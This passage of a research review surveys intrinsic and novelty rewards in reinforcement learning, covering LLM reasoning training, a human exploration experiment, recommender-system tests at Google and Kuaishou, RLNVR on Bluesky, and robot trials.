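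The bonus had a clearer effect on the link between confidence and correctness. Under plain GRPO, the model's confidence was at first higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but this gap disappeared during training. With the bonus, the gap remained. The model trained with the bonus learned more slowly at first but later overtook the one without it and reached a higher final score.

Dai and colleagues also tested PPO with a bonus based on disagreement between several estimates of an answer's value. With 16 estimates, the bonus raised average accuracy from 46.5% to 48.6%, but with two it made almost no difference. The disagreement shrank during training, as a count-based bonus would.

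Other methods measure novelty by comparing answers with each other. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's internal representations, which are lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adopts this bonus with a weight of 0.1. It averages the representations over an answer to get a vector h and pays the answer's leverage score:

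r_int = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

The matrix Σ describes how the vectors in the batch are spread, and the score is high if h points in a direction that few other vectors share. Suppose eight answers have vectors of length 1, and Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of hhᵀ over them. If seven of the vectors point the same way and the eighth is at right angles to them, the seven answers earn 1/8 each and the eighth earns 1/2. An unusual direction does not necessarily mean better reasoning, so the verifier is still needed to check which of the unusual answers are right.

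*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) also rewards variety across a group of answers. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a curiosity reward to training on human preferences and reports more varied outputs with comparable alignment. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes EVOL-RL, which combines a novelty reward with a majority vote to counter the collapse of confidence-based training.

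The experiments in *CDE* use a rule-based verifier that compares answers with a key, and they don't deliberately add errors to its judgements. With a noisy verifier, the bonus could make some errors more harmful. If the verifier accepts a rare trick answer, that answer gets the full reward plus a large bonus for being surprising, so the model may learn the trick sooner than it would without the bonus.

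### Problems the model never solves

The gain in problems solved at least once in 16 attempts suggests that a bonus can help with problems the model rarely solves. If the model never solves a problem, the verifier's reward cannot guide learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because every answer was wrong.

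The effect of *CDE*'s bonus in this situation depends on how the verifier scores wrong answers. If a wrong answer earns 0, the bonus's limit, |r_ext|/c, is also 0, so there is no bonus and no update. If it earns −1, only the bonus distinguishes the answers. For example, two wrong answers with rewards of −0.7 and −0.9 get advantages of +1 and −1, so the model makes a full-sized update towards the more surprising one, which may be no closer to the solution.

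Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied such a case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a map with ten branches, each ten nodes long, spreading from a centre, and asked it for the path to the end of one branch. The model never found a correct path. Dr. GRPO made no progress, and neither did two methods that give credit to individual steps. These two methods estimate a step's value by continuing from it many times, so if every continuation fails, every step gets the same value.

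They also tested a method that encourages variety by rewarding the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, but it failed as well. When nearly all attempts fail, this method makes very large updates away from them, and the model started repeating the same characters. A stronger KL penalty stopped the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero. This method is not a novelty bonus, so the result does not rule out bonuses like *CDE*'s. But the space to search is far larger than in DeepSea, where a grid with 30 rows has only 930 moves to try. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰ different texts.

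Adding easier problems to the training data worked where these methods had failed. When half the training problems were maps with five branches of five nodes, the model also learned to solve the large maps, with the same algorithm and a reward only for correct paths. But the easier problems had to require the same skill as the large maps. Maps with two branches taught the model to check only two branches before answering, and maps with branches of two nodes taught it to look up the answer without searching. In both cases it learned the easy maps but still failed on the large ones.

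## Evidence from human learners and from systems in use

People also search for rewards that are many steps away, and researchers have modelled this search using intrinsic rewards from machine learning. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave volunteers a task with a version of the noisy TV, a source of random images that traps some artificial agents.

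### People in a maze with a random region

Participants saw an image on a screen, clicked one of three disks below it and moved to another image. There were 61 images, or states. Six formed a path to the goal, and two were traps that led back to the start of the path. At the fourth state on the path, one disk led to a region of 50 further images, one of which was chosen at random. In this region, which contained no reward, one disk always led back to the path and the other two led to another random image. Each participant played five episodes, and each episode ended at a goal.

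The participants knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. They all reached the same one, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. The researchers varied the value of that goal between participants, so those who found 2 francs had good reason to keep looking, while those who found 4 francs had none. The analysis included 57 of the 63 people recruited.

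The random region attracted them. During the first episode, the share of time they spent there rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half to the second, while the share spent in the traps fell by about as much. (The first visit proves nothing, because the first disk that anyone chose at the fourth state always led to the region.)

The attraction lasted until the experiment ended. The 2-franc group took about as long to return to the goal in each of episodes 2 to 5. Modirshanechi and colleagues consider this too much exploration, since an ideal learner would have worked out the structure and lost interest. But a better goal could have been in the region, and seeing all 50 images takes about 225 random moves on average. The 4-franc group is a cleaner test. They spent less time in the region, but some still went back. The analysis may understate how much this group explored, because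 the researchers excluded four people as inattentive for taking more than three times their group's average number of moves, and three of the four were in the 4-franc group.

Poor memory does not explain the detours. When asked afterwards to draw the connections between images, 30 of the 57 participants correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last state before the goal.

### Which intrinsic reward fits best

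Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four models of the participants' choices. Three combined the monetary reward with an intrinsic reward (novelty, surprise or information gain). The fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its initial estimates were optimistic. The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest.

The novelty reward has the same logarithmic form as in the simulations by Gruaz and colleagues. After 200 moves, an image seen once has a novelty of 5.3 and one seen 20 times has 2.3, so a region with 50 rarely seen images stays attractive for a long time. Surprise also persists there, at log 50 = 3.9 per random move, even for someone who knows the odds of each image, whereas information gain fades as the person learns those odds.

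Novelty was the best model for most participants, and information gain came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first episode and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. However, the model has 27 adjustable parameters, and the researchers say they cannot be confident that it reflects the real mental process. A signal other than the four candidates might fit better.

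The experiment therefore shows which signal people appear to follow, but it doesn't show which signal is best for a machine. It also cannot show whether novelty made people's learning steadier, because researchers cannot switch off a person's curiosity for comparison. The reward was sparse and delayed, but it was not noisy, because the goal always gave the same amount.

### Google's test of a reward for new interests

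Recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles each user sees, receive an extrinsic reward for engagement, such as clicks, watch time or return visits. This reward is noisy because people also stop watching for reasons unrelated to the recommendations, and it can be delayed because a return visit may come days later. Companies test changes to these systems with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions.

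Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested an intrinsic reward on a Google platform with billions of users. They trained their agent with a version of REINFORCE and multiplied the return for a recommendation by four if the user enjoyed the item and its topic was absent from the user's previous seven days of activity. This applied to 19% of cases in their logged data.

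Multiplying the extrinsic reward, unlike adding a bonus, leaves the reward at zero when the user ignores a new topic, so the agent has no incentive to show unfamiliar items that nobody wants. But the multiplier also magnifies errors in the extrinsic reward, so an accidental click that adds 1 to the return on a familiar topic adds 4 on a new one.

The live test lasted six weeks and compared the same agent with and without the multiplier. The multiplier significantly improved the company's main measure of user enjoyment and the number of days on which users returned. Users in the multiplier group also engaged with more topics than the control group, and this gap widened over time. In a second, two-week test, the agent also received a marker for past items that had been both new and enjoyable. This brought further gains over the multiplier alone, and more of the occasional users became regular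 ones.

Two other forms of exploration did not help. A bonus for more random recommendations produced no significant gain, and a stronger version did slightly worse. Rewarding items from new content providers, instead of new topics, had no clear effect on enjoyment in live use, even though in tests on logged data it had raised the share of recommendations that were both relevant and from a new provider from 7.8% to 8.7%.

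Chen and colleagues do not name the platform, define the enjoyment measure or give the number of users in each group. They plot the main gains but do not state their size in the text. Their test is good evidence that rewarding new interests improved the service, but it does not measure how steadily the agent learned or how much data it needed. The service may have improved simply because users enjoyed the variety.

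A/B tests may also miss some benefits of exploration. Chen (2023) and other Google researchers report that ordinary tests often show exploration having a neutral or negative effect on engagement, probably because both groups choose from the same videos. A video that gains viewers through exploration then becomes available to the control group too. The researchers ran live experiments on one of the largest short-video platforms to measure how exploration changes the pool of videos and how a larger pool affects users in the long term. Their algorithm, the Neural Linear Bandit, builds exploration into the ranking model and does not add an intrinsic reward.

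### Kuaishou's late and noisy reward

The company behind the Chinese video app Kuaishou tried to train its recommender on an even later signal, the time until a user next opens the app. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe this reward as noisy, biased towards very active users, and usually hours late. They report that the delay makes training unstable because the policy has changed by the time the reward arrives.

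The system combines several remedies. It learns separate policies for more and less active users, and it scores each return by dividing the return time by that user's predicted return time, so lower scores are better. Suppose 60% of all returns happen within 20 hours. If the model gives a frequent user a 20% chance of taking longer than that, the predicted return time is at least 0.2 × 20 = 4 hours. For an occasional user with an 80% chance of taking longer, it is at least 0.8 × 20 = 16 hours. Using these minimums as the predictions, a return after 8 hours scores 2 for the frequent user and 0.5 for the occasional user.

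The system also includes an intrinsic reward from random network distillation, which is high for users whose recent behaviour is unfamiliar to the agent. The agent adds this reward to watch time and other immediate feedback, and estimates their total separately from the return time. To stabilise training, however, Cai and colleagues rely on a separate term that limits how far the policy moves from the one that collected the data.

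The researchers compared the system with the cross-entropy method, a standard way of searching for good ranking settings, in a live test lasting more than 100 days. App openings rose by 0.45%, daily users by 0.2%, and the share of users returning the next day by 0.053%. Much of the improvement came between days 80 and 100, and the researchers do not explain why. They say that changes of this size are statistically significant on such platforms, but give neither confidence intervals nor the number of users.

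The test does not show whether the intrinsic reward contributed to these gains, because the control group used an entirely different learning method. Even the researchers' simulations only compare using all the remedies at once with using none. The researchers left TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, out of the live test because its training was unstable. That instability supports the claim that late rewards can destabilise learning, but not the claim that an intrinsic reward fixes the problem. Google's test of its multiplier is therefore the only one of these live tests that isolates the effect of an intrinsic reward.

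Other work on recommender systems does not fill this gap. *AURO* (2023) reports a live A/B test of a system with its own exploration module, but compares the system with random network distillation only in a simulator. Zhu and Van Roy developed exploration methods for sparse and delayed user feedback, but tested them only in simulators.

Such tests may be rare because live exploration is slow and risks losing users. *UnifiedRL* (2024) reports that collecting one set of exploration data by adding noise to the system's actions often took five days or more on its platform, and that too much exploration drove some users away.

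### RLNVR and social-media engagement

In *RLNVR* (reinforcement learning from non-verified rewards), Krishnan and Evans (2025) used noisy engagement data from the social network Bluesky to train a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to write posts about news articles. Each past post scored 9 points per repost, 4 per reply and 1 per like.

Popular accounts would dominate these scores, so the method subtracts each user's own average:

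normalised score = engagement − average engagement of the user's last five posts with links

A post with 3 reposts, 2 replies and 15 likes scores 50. If its author averages 40, the normalised score is +10. A post by an author who averages 400 gets −10 if it scores 390, although it drew far more attention.

Subtracting the baseline removes differences between accounts in average score, but not in spread. An account whose scores vary by hundreds still produces much larger positive and negative values than one whose scores vary by five. One unusual post can also distort an average of only five. If one post scored 1,000 and the other four scored 10 each, the average is 208, and the next post that scores 10 gets −198. Users with no history get a baseline of zero, so all their engagement counts as a success.

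The model never published anything during training. The method compared each new post with the old ones and rewarded the model when the post resembled a successful one. This is a cleaned-up extrinsic reward, not an intrinsic one, and the model can earn it without writing anything people would like.

In an early run, the model wrote varied posts for the first 80 steps, but after about 100, all eight attempts at each article were identical and contained little more than the headline and a link. Krishnan and Evans suggest that the model treated identical answers as safe because they led to no update. The lack of updates explains why the model kept giving identical answers, but not why it started. The penalties for repetition and other faults are a more likely cause of the collapse, since together they could outweigh the rewards and favour bland answers. The researchers later reduced these penalties,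 added one for identical answers and changed the training algorithm.

The RLNVR evaluation covers six prompts. The share of complete answers rose from 67% to 100%, and the share with substantial repetition fell from 28% to 17%. The paper also reports that "training stability" rose from 65% to 98%, without explaining how this was measured. It calls the results preliminary and leaves tests with real readers to future work, so although RLNVR has learned from live data, it has not yet been shown to help in live use.

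### Trials on physical robots

The most direct evidence from physical robots comes from a test by Sukhija and colleagues of SOMBRL, which adds a bonus for model uncertainty. A radio-controlled car using SOMBRL learned a difficult parking manoeuvre in 20 real episodes. It did better with less data than an earlier method that also learned a model of the car but planned without such a bonus. This supports the claim that intrinsic rewards reduce the data needed, but only on one task, and it provides little evidence about whether they stabilise learning.

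Such experiments are hard to repeat often enough to compare methods. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes a humanoid robot that set its own goals and discovered that it could use some objects as tools to move others. One version received an intrinsic reward for learning progress, and another chose at random which kind of goal to practise. The researchers could not complete enough runs to tell which version learned better.

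*Bayesian Curiosity for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a test on a physical robot arm that learned to reach for an object. Because robot experiments are slow, the researchers compared their bonus only with random network distillation, the strongest alternative in simulation. The test therefore does not show whether either bonus was better than no bonus.

*Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model to recognise progress on a task, then uses it as a fixed source of reward while the robot learns. In one run of each method, a real robot arm reached the target performance in 15 minutes with this reward and in about 45 with a sparse reward alone. The difference shows how much a sparse reward can slow learning on a real robot. However, this fixed reward is not intrinsic in the sense used here, and an intrinsic reward would not necessarily save as much time.
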